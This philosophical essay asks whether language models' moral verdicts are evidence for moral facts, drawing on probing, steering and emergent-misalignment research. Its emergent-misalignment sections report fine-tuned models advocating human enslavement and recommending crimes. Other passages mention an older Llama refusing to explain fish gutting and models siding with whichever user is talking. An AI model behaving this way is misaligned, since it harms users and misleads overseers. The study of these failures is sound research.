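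If a model condemns children for burning a cat but not for washing one, it isn't condemning whatever children do, as the child-hater in the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare does. But replacing burning with washing changes several things at once, including how many violent words the prompt contains. To separate the effect of cruelty from that of violent words, we could add a description of a vet cremating a dead cat, which mentions fire but no cruelty. We could also describe children shutting a cat in an airtight box and watching until it stopped moving, which is cruel but uses no violent words. If the model condemns only the two cruel acts, its verdicts follow the cruelty more closely than the vocabulary.

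Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested 14 models on 227 pairs of this kind. Each pair consists of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, as when someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Eighty of the pairs are moral, and most of the others concern prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. They included the non-moral pairs because a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally", and a model might respond to any of these. They found that mostly the same components produce moral verdicts and verdicts on other norms. A change of verdict is therefore weak evidence for the moral facts realists believe in, since a model's verdict on a rude remark can change in the same way, and few people think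 etiquette is more than convention.

The wording of a case can matter even when the act stays the same. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025). In the first, the 2024 model GPT-4o outscored non-expert people on four of five dimensions of moral competence, using ethical cases from published datasets. The second used new cases that avoided morally loaded language and buried the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. MINT cites this second experiment as the most striking evidence that such favourable results "dissolve under closer scrutiny". Newer models may do better, but the second design is a much better way to run Sturgeon's test, because describing the children as "vicious" gives the model the answer.

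Even a perfectly controlled test cannot show that the property a model attributes to something is real. We could ask a model to apply a seventeenth-century judge's criteria for witchcraft to a description of an old woman who muttered a curse before her neighbour's cow died. If we change the curse to a blessing, the model may well change its answer from "witch" to "not a witch". Its answer depends on the description in just the way its verdict on the cat does, even though no one was ever a witch. The changed answer shows that the model can apply the word to new cases.

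This doesn't refute Sturgeon. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he provisionally grants that moral facts exist and uses the test only to find out whether they explain anything. If burning the cat would be wrong and washing it wouldn't, the model's verdicts vary with the moral facts about the two described acts. But anyone who doubts that such facts exist will say only that the verdicts vary with the descriptions.

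We also can't run the fixed-facts version of the test by rewriting the prompt. We could describe the burning exactly as before and add that it isn't wrong in this story, but that would change what the prompt claims about morality without changing whether such an act would be wrong. If the model then withdraws its verdict, we have learned that it defers to what users tell it. Rewriting the prompt also doesn't change the weights, so it can't show why the model responds to cruelty at all. Showing that would require altering the training text.

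### How the model differs from the passer-by

The passer-by sees the children, while the model has only a description of them. If someone washes a cat and tells the model that he set it on fire, the model will condemn something that never happened. Its verdict depends on a real act only if the description does. A careful witness's description usually does, because a witness who had seen the children washing the cat would have written something else. A model that accepts video doesn't need a witness, but it still interprets the video using what it learned in training.

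The model also learns morality almost entirely from other people's judgments. Harman asked whether the passer-by's reaction might simply reflect a moral sense she acquired from her upbringing, and a model's judgments do seem to reflect its training in this way. But the passer-by has also been hurt herself, and may once have pulled a cat's tail and seen how it reacted. A model that has only read about such things depends on the people who wrote about them. If wrongness doesn't help explain their judgments, it doesn't help explain the model's either, so Harman's dispute with Sturgeon has to be settled for people first.

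Learning at second hand doesn't by itself make the moral case worse than the physical one. The model has never observed a cloud chamber, so its judgments about protons also depend on other people's reports. Klincewicz and Frank's microscope comparison is therefore misleading for this kind of model, which is more like a library of reports from people who say they have looked through a microscope. Those reports are useful only if some of these people saw what was there.

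Pock and colleagues also point out that a person forms concepts and uses them at the same time, whereas a model's weights change during training and normally stay fixed while people use it. After seeing the burning, the passer-by might change their view of what children are capable of and revise other beliefs to fit. Sturgeon relied on repeated corrections of this sort to explain how people's moral outlooks could become reliable. A model can reconsider a verdict within a conversation, but its conclusions won't change its weights unless developers use the conversation in later training.

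The most important difference is in what feedback training rewards. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text, whether a racist or an abolitionist wrote it, and isn't rewarded for agreeing with either. In the feedback phase, the model is rewarded for answers that raters approve of, so those answers become more likely whether or not they are true.

Raters' approval also affects what models say about protons, but the raters can consult a textbook whose claims depend on measurements. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic check of whether an answer is correct or a program runs. Nobody has such a check for moral wrongness. Klincewicz and Frank make a similar point about engineers, who can test a device that detects molecules but have no agreed way to test one that detects moral facts. Railton, in the Future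 of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, argues that developers can't simply give machines our value system, because we don't have a single one. He suggests they might instead enable a machine to learn the most justified one. But to train a model towards that goal, developers would need a way to tell justified answers from popular ones.

In some cases we can test whether approval explains a verdict. Suppose someone who cut down a neighbour's tree describes the quarrel to a model, and then the neighbour describes exactly the same facts. If the model sides with whoever is talking, the difference between its verdicts is explained by the wish to please users that feedback training tends to instil, or something that functions like one, and not by the morality of cutting down the tree. The test resembles asking whether Toscanini's admirers would have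 cheered a mediocre conductor with the same publicity. But if the verdict stays the same, that doesn't show that wrongness explains it, since the raters may have shared a view about cutting down trees.

### The model's capacities and the moral facts

A philosopher might object that this treats the model as a mere product of its training, when perhaps it can think about morality for itself. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that we should credit a system with an ethics of its own when three capacities explain what it does better than training or outside rules do. These are the capacities to work out which moral principles to follow, to intend to act on them, and to revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu defines these capacities by what they do, so a system could have them without being conscious.

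Lu compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, relied on massive search and human-written rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo learned to play Go well enough to beat the best players, who then began to study moves it had found. People explained Deep Blue's success by what its designers had put into it, but Lu thinks the best explanation of AlphaGo's success includes a flexible ability of its own. Similarly, if an AI developed new moral principles that people could learn from, the best explanation might be that it had moral capacities.

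Lu thinks current language models don't meet this standard, because they produce moral statements by predicting tokens and can't derive principles for themselves. The first reason is weak by Lu's own criterion, which concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it. Whether models can derive principles is an empirical question, and Lazar thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Explaining a model's verdicts by its training is also compatible with explaining them by its capacities. Training could explain how the model came to have a capacity, and the capacity could then explain its verdicts, just as upbringing and moral sensibility both help explain the passer-by's judgment.

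However, even if a model's own moral capacities explain its output, it doesn't follow that moral facts do. Harman explains the passer-by's judgment by her moral sensibility, which is a capacity of hers, and concludes that we don't need moral facts to explain it. He could say the same about a model that met all of Lu's conditions. Lu accepts that these conditions don't settle whether there are moral facts.

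Moral facts could also explain the output of a system with no moral capacities, just as the temperature explains a thermometer's reading. If Sturgeon is right that the badness of slavery helped turn people against it, then that badness also helps explain why a simple program that repeats the most common opinion in recent books would output "slavery is wrong."

Facts about which moves lead to wins help explain how AlphaGo plays, but moral facts might not explain a model's moral capacities in the same way. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning in training, and the rules of Go determine who has won regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves. A model that reflected on its moral principles could make them more consistent, and might persuade people to adopt them. But unless something in its training or experience depended on which acts were actually wrong, its reflection could be as impressive as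 AlphaGo's play without being evidence of moral facts.

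## What has been found inside models

Training favours a network that distinguishes cruelty from kindness. Researchers have looked for such distinctions in the activations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can inspect. Most of these models are much smaller than the ones people now use every day.

Two of the studies start from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt helped develop. According to the theory, people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The theory describes what people respond to, not which of these concerns really make acts wrong.

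### Six moral directions

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one probe for each of the six foundations. A language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences per foundation, based on human examples. In each pair, one sentence had moral content, such as a betrayal, and the other was morally neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson fitted each probe to 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight. The main model studied was OLMo-2 1B, a small model that had been through the first phase of training but had received no feedback from raters.

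The probes were almost always right, but with so few test sentences that means little. The more informative result is how the six directions relate to one another, which Reblitz-Richardson measured by the cosine of the angle between each pair:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a·b* / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The average cosine between pairs of moral probes was about 0.26, or an angle of 75 degrees. A cosine near 1 for every pair would mean that the probes all shared a single direction for "this is about morality", while a cosine near 0 would mean that the model represents betrayal and cruelty, for example, as having nothing in common. The same procedure gave 0.013, almost exactly a right angle, for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and grammaticality.

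Suppose each of the six moral directions is the sum of a component common to all six and a component of its own, with all of these components at right angles to one another. In this simple model, the cosine between any two directions is the share of each one's squared length that comes from the common component, so a cosine of 0.26 means that share is about a quarter.

The measured similarity between probes depends heavily on how the sentences are paired. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with a single shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between probes rose to 0.53, because every probe was partly detecting the difference from that set. The moral probes avoid this problem because each moral sentence has its own neutral partner.

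The common component appears early in training:

| Training step | Average cosine | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

So predicting text is enough to produce the common component, and raters' preferences can't be why it exists. But it might not be specifically moral. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also upsetting, and the six directions may have emotional tone in common. One of the non-moral probes was for sentiment, but a single emotional concept can't show whether several would share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson describes the control that would settle this, a set of emotional but non-moral concepts with matched neutral sentences, but did not run it. If sentences about landslides, illnesses and lost pets, which are upsetting but need not involve wrongdoing,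 also gave an average cosine of 0.26, the common component would probably be emotional.

The six categories may also come more from the researcher than from the model. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped a larger OLMo model's activations for the moral sentences without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The probes find the foundations because they are trained with the labels.

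A non-reductive naturalist might still see the common component as support. On that view, wrongness consists of different natural properties in different cases, so a model that had learned to recognise wrongness should represent betrayal and cruelty as different but related. Reblitz-Richardson found roughly this. But people also use the same words to blame others for both, and a model could learn the relation from those words even if nothing were morally wrong.

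### Steering moral concerns

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. They are seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each of five foundations, the researchers collected about 200 short scenarios and calculated a direction at every layer:

*v* = average activation for the foundation's scenarios − average activation for comparison scenarios

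The comparison scenarios involved other foundations or breaches of mere convention. The researchers then tested the directions on ordinary writing, using Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the relevant posts scored higher along the direction than the baseline. But some of the differences were small, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even though the researchers used whichever layer separated the posts best.

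Later training changed these directions but did not create them. It made care stand out more in the smaller Llama model, and made all five foundations stand out less in the smallest Qwen model. This agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the structure forms while a model learns to predict text.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a direction, and people can often tell what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most. In one Llama model, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. The moral features were strongest in the middle layers of the Llama models, around layers 15 to 19, but they were strongest in the last layers of the largest Qwen model examined this way.

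In the steering tests, each model answered a standard questionnaire about moral concerns while the researchers added or subtracted one of the directions. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. Steering with ten sparse features usually had a larger effect. It also shifted the models' answers about politics as moral foundations psychology would predict, since people who care more about loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to be more conservative.

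These directions therefore help cause the models' answers. It is less certain that they are specifically moral. Liga and colleagues found that mostly the same components produce moral verdicts and verdicts on manners or prudence, so a direction that separates moral from conventional cases may rely on components that handle both. In any case, the questionnaire measures how much weight a model gives to each concern, so steering can make a model rate obedience more highly without changing how important obedience is.

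### Eliciting moral judgments without labels

Probes depend on human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to do without labels by using an existing algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It gives a base model a collection of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and looks for the assignment of "true" and "false" that the model finds most coherent. In outline, it maximizes:

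score = the sum, over all claims, of log p(this claim's label | the claim and all the other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions

The algorithm starts with a few random labels. It then proposes labels for more claims, revises earlier ones, and generally keeps the changes that raise the score. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from the rest.

Alizadeh and colleagues tried this on four base models with 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments. The resulting labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the smallest Llama model did barely better than chance. On everyday cases from a second benchmark, ETHICS, agreement rose from 65% to 86% for that model and from 67% to 96% for a Mistral model.

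The improvement was much smaller on the utilitarian questions in ETHICS, where the same two models reached only 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But their sample question is only about which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant, so the low scores may have little to do with moral reasoning.

The experiment explains why fairly little later training can turn a base model into one that gives conventional moral verdicts. The base model has already learned the pattern, and developers only have to bring it out. A realist might add that the algorithm resembles the search for reflective equilibrium, which Sturgeon relies on. If moral judgments respond to something real, we would expect them to fit together this well.

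Judgments about what most people would call wrong are as consistent with one another as judgments about what is wrong, and these benchmarks can't distinguish the two. The Norm Bank is presented as a record of what people think. ETHICS excludes cases on which its annotators disagreed, which leaves those where the popular answer is clearest. The algorithm doesn't use human labels, but Alizadeh and colleagues still needed them to decide whether its answers were correct. The same method might have worked equally well on false beliefs, such as a witch-hunter's opinions about witches.

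### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) on examples of insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, some of the models then said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, so training on insecure code isn't enough to produce the effect.

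OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables, but the retrained model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

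A model trained on bad advice about cars can learn to be bad in general, which is called emergent misalignment, instead of learning only to give bad advice about cars. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two outcomes. To get the narrow behaviour, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's outputs too much elsewhere. The general solution fitted the training examples better (it had a lower training loss) and was more stable when the researchers disturbed it. The direction behind it also had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text. Experts surveyed before the results were known had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

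This result gives realists some of their best material. Bad car advice and bank robbery have little in common physically, so if a small change to a model produces both, the model presumably represents something they share. A realist can say they share wrongness. Realists had already argued that "wrong" belongs in explanations because it unifies cases that no non-moral description unifies. Here a network seems to have learned to group cases in the same way because that was the easiest way to fit the data.

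But the training data need not involve anything immoral. Anders Woodruff produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A realist could reply that people associate odd tastes with bad character, but then the model is using an association in people's writing, not a property that the tastes and the crimes share.

### A moral distinction or a type of character

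On the rival reading, the model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning leads it to imitate one of them. Fiction, journalism and history are full of villains who lie, sneer and want power. A model that has learned this type of character can predict that someone who knowingly gives dangerous advice about brakes might also recommend robbing a bank.

OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model behind GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a wartime pilot laughing about firing on a crowd and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction. The researchers named it the "misaligned persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models reduced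 them.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on four open-weight models. In one of them, steering a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. To check whether any disturbance to a network would have this effect, they also steered 50 randomly chosen features in each of three models. The random features averaged at most 0.2% misaligned answers, compared with 2% to 5% for the features chosen for their meaning.

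They then ran a million web pages through the models to see which activated these features most. Pages about villains, domination and abuse came up repeatedly, along with sarcastic opinion pieces on all sorts of topics. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't show that the models learned the features from pages like these.

Fine-tuning on the pages themselves didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material led to misalignment in up to 10% of cases. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the role of assistant, rather than teach it a new one.

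Strengthening some features reverses the effect. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.5% to about 1%. Being polite and tentative is typical of a helpful assistant, but it hardly makes an act right. This result is easier to explain if steering changes which character the model imitates than if it moves the model along a scale from wrong to right.

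The two readings partly overlap, because villains are partly defined by the wrong things they do. To learn what a villain is like, a model presumably has to learn which acts people count as villainous. The readings differ over traits that go with villainy without being wrong in themselves. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi observes that the fine-tuned models do whatever sounds most evil at the time, unlike someone trying to cause harm effectively, who wouldn't announce that humans should be slaves. This behaviour favours the character reading.

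Training models to behave well gives a similar result. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Mistral model on answers that followed one of four sets of principles: consequentialist, Kantian, Aristotelian, or based on subordination to human authority. Even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts, the models became safer across many kinds of request. But each model also came to endorse the outlook behind its training answers. The consequentialist model, for instance, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones. If the training had only strengthened a representation of rightness, we might expect the four models to end up with more similar views. A realist can point out that all four became safer, and that people also agree about harassment while disagreeing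 about Kantian ethics.

Other experiments count against the simplest version of either reading. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data. The farther the question, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (average rank correlation −0.73). Models that were only told to act evil showed no such pattern on average, so emergent misalignment isn't the same as switching to an evil character for every purpose.

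Li and colleagues also doubt that there is one direction for misalignment, although Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converged on the same one. Li and colleagues found that the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 4% to 15%. Rewriting a dataset from advice into code, or the reverse, also weakened the effect by about half on average. A realist who thinks the direction represents wrongness has to explain why it depends so much on whether the bad advice is written as conversation or as code.

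The method of fine-tuning matters too. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a Qwen model on insecure code. When they adjusted only a small set of added weights, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they adjusted all its weights. When the training data was bad medical advice, steering a model away from the persona direction during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%. The direction is evidently one of several routes to bad behaviour, and training may produce misalignment by another route when that one is blocked.

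A quick recovery from misalignment can be misleading evidence that a model's good character survived. OpenAI's researchers restored a model to normal with only 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that the good character was still there. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery in other models was largely due to a difference in the length of the training answers.

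The character reading fits the evidence better, if "character" means a loose collection of traits that fine-tuning brings out more in some contexts than in others. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is more efficient, but this is compatible with both readings, because reusing any pattern the model has already learned can be efficient, whether the pattern is a moral distinction or a stock villain.

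### Wrongness and the representation of wrongness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a single direction controlling good and bad behaviour, even if researchers found one in every model they tried, would represent goodness itself. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that many things usually go along with real goodness but differ from it greatly in some cases. The direction might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They cite an older Llama model that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They think the result would probably be bad if a very powerful system pushed the world as far as possible towards whatever the direction represents.

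This objection assumes that real goodness exists and that the direction fails to represent it, so an error theorist couldn't make it in this form. But it raises a problem for realists. To show that a direction represents wrongness and not disapproval, a researcher would need cases in which people approve of wrong acts or disapprove of acts that aren't wrong, and would have to know which acts are really wrong. Every study described here relies on human labels, questionnaires or an AI judge to decide what counts as wrong or misaligned, and none of these can identify a wrong act that nearly everybody approves of.

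Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish having a concept of goodness from being driven by it, and emergent misalignment illustrates the difference. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that misaligned versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as more harmful than the original model did. Apparently these models could still classify conduct as harmful while engaging in it.

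Harman replied that the perverse children are moved by their belief that an act is wrong, not by its wrongness. The same reply works for a fine-tuned model. If the model recommends robbing a bank because training made it favour whatever it represents as wrong, its representation of the robbery as wrong explains the recommendation. The model would have recommended the robbery even if that representation had been mistaken.

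Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. When this changes the model's verdict on an act from permissible to wrong, they have changed the model's representation of the act, but not the act itself or whether it is wrong. In the terms of Woodward's theory of causation, they have intervened on the representation, and the change in the verdict shows that the representation is one of the verdict's causes. They haven't intervened on wrongness, so the experiment doesn't show that wrongness causes anything.

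Steering also doesn't rule out that wrongness helps explain a model's moral judgments. Pressing on a closed eye can make a person see a flash, which shows that activity in the eye causes visual experiences, but light still plays a part in ordinary vision. Similarly, if steering made a model say that protons have a negative charge, their positive charge would still help explain why the model normally says they are positive. Researchers who set the strength of a representation themselves override whatever usually determines it, so they can't learn the usual cause from the result.

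Finer measurements of the same kind wouldn't help decide whether Sturgeon or Harman is right about why people condemn cruelty. Once the training data and procedure are fixed, the moral facts make no further difference to the results. A network trained in the same way on what people wrote would give the same probe readings and respond to steering in the same way in either case.

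## Whether agreement between models is evidence of moral facts

Looking inside one network can't show why people condemn cruelty in the text it learned from. Comparing many networks might seem more promising. Physicists trust their figure for the proton's mass partly because laboratories with different instruments got the same one, and a moral realist might hope to use separately trained models in the same way. The argument would be:

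1. Separately trained models arrive at similar representations.
2. The best explanation of this is that they represent the same reality.
3. Moral representations are among those on which models converge.
4. So moral facts are part of the best explanation of what models learn.

Researchers have worked mostly on the first premise, and mostly with pictures and captions that have nothing to do with morality.

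### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that things cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same things. If a network must model those things to predict either photographs or sentences well, then good enough networks should end up with much the same model.

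Researchers can't test this by comparing activations number by number, because one network's vectors may be longer than another's, and even two runs of the same training program produce directions that don't match. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture they found the ten others with the closest vectors, did the same for its caption, and counted how many items the two lists shared:

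alignment = the average, over all picture–caption pairs, of (shared neighbours ÷ 10)

The score would be 1 for two networks that agreed on every neighbour and about 0.01 for two unrelated networks. Language models that predicted text better generally scored higher, but the best score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

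They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that some networks would converge in an idealized world where each observation corresponds to exactly one event. What these networks learn is how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

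PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

In that world, the quantity is the same whether a network learns from pictures or from words.

Colour is their clearest real example. They derived one arrangement of colours from which colours appear near each other in photographs, and another from which colour words appear near each other in text. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

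The most impressive evidence of convergence comes from networks that learned from different kinds of data, and nobody has a comparable result for wrongness. Huh and colleagues concede that it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Similarly, a picture can show children, flames and a cat, but a network trained only on pictures would have no obvious reason to group it with a picture of someone forging a cheque. Models seem to learn about wrongness almost entirely from what people say about it.

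### What converges

Four papers from 2026 dispute how much convergence these tests reveal. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size can inflate its scores. Some measures find similarity between long vectors that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They then found a threshold *τ* that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded:

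calibrated score = (observed score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if the observed score is below *τ*

One standard measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Calibration lowered its correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

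Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that networks agree closely even on neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two networks may pick the same neighbours for a car because there are few other vehicles to choose from. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but organize the things within each category differently.

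*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, whereas centered kernel alignment is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all of a network's inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this overlap generally grew with the models' size, even after calibration. But when distances also had to match closely, about 94% of the agreement disappeared, both locally and globally.

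In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize all of these conclusions. A shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links the trees shared were of this kind, so the global result mostly repeats the local one. The fall that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to a stricter test, because an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection. Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating the best match over all layers can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, this calibration changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85, but the correlation stayed positive when they compared fixed layers. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

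Agreement about neighbours, at least at the level of broad categories, survives all of these criticisms. That may be enough for the realist, because the distinction between cruelty and kindness is broad, and the argument doesn't require networks to agree on how much worse arson is than theft. So it is reasonable to accept a modest form of the first premise.

### Dragons and shared human experience

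The second premise is much weaker. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share a structure but deny that this shows they have found the fundamental structure of reality. One of their examples is the word "dragon". In a network trained on English, its vector is close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and in a network trained on Portuguese, the vectors for the corresponding Portuguese words are also close together. Pictures of dragons are likewise close to pictures of serpents and monsters. The networks' representations of dragons agree even though dragons don't exist, and the same would presumably be true of witches.

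Networks may converge on "dragon" because they accurately model stories about dragons, which exist even though dragons don't. Convergence on "wrong" might likewise show only that the networks accurately model what people say about wrongness, which Harman can accept.

Ramidi and Scharp also discuss properties that depend on the observer. For example, the same room-temperature water feels cold to a person's warmed hand and hot to their cooled one. They add that many philosophers think words such as "good" and "ought" don't describe the world at all, and that naturalists, who think these words do describe it, generally don't regard goodness as fundamental.

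Ramidi and Scharp deny that the shared structure captures reality at the fundamental level, but they take no position on whether it is accurate. Their denial doesn't count against Sturgeon, who needs the structure only to be accurate. He thinks that wrongness consists of other natural properties, so he would not expect it to be fundamental.

Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure by saying that people put their experiences into everything they make. Hikers come across mountains, trails and tents together, so they write about and photograph them together, and networks learn these patterns from both the text and the photographs. Engineers also design cameras to record the light that human eyes can see, and compression software to discard details that people wouldn't notice. The agreement between pictures and text about colour is therefore weaker evidence of a reality independent of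 human beings than it first appears. Ramidi and Scharp suggest a more demanding comparison, with an alien intelligence whose senses developed in a very different environment.

A realist can accept this explanation. Wrongness might help explain why people react as they do to cruelty, just as mountains help explain why people experience mountains. But Harman and Sturgeon disagreed about whether wrongness does explain these reactions, and the agreement between networks gives neither of them a new reason for his view.

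Some of the agreement may come from the wording of the text more than from what it is about. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found that concepts from the same topic clustered together reliably in three of them, but synonyms with quite different wording did so in only one. If the models had converged on meanings, the synonyms should have clustered at least as reliably. The researchers think the pattern fits shared statistics about which words occur together better than it fits a deeper convergence, though they don't regard the question as settled.

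Similar structure also doesn't settle what a representation is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. If wrongness and disapproval coincide throughout the training text, training more networks on it won't show which of the two their representations are about.

### One hundred and one judges

Agreement is good evidence when the parties would have made different mistakes. Suppose 101 judges each answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is:

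P(at least 51 right) = the sum, from *j* = 51 to 101, of C(101, *j*) × 0.6^*j* × 0.4^(101 − *j*) ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* judges out of 101. Each judge is only slightly better than a coin toss, but the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

Now suppose that all 101 judges learned the same rule from the same book, and that the rule gives the wrong answer for 10 out of 100 kinds of case. If they follow it perfectly, they will agree on every case, including the 10 kinds they get wrong. Adding a thousand judges who follow the same rule would not change any of the verdicts.

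Pooling can still look impressive in this situation. Suppose each judge also misapplies the rule 20% of the time, independently of the others. A single judge is then right in 74% of cases, if all kinds are equally common:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The 0.1 × 0.2 term covers cases where a judge misapplies a mistaken rule and gets the right answer by accident. A majority vote removes almost all the random slips, so its verdicts nearly always match the rule from the book. This raises accuracy to 90%, but the majority is now almost always wrong on the 10 kinds of case where the rule is mistaken.

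Language models seem to be more like the judges with the book. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual figure among human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

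effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

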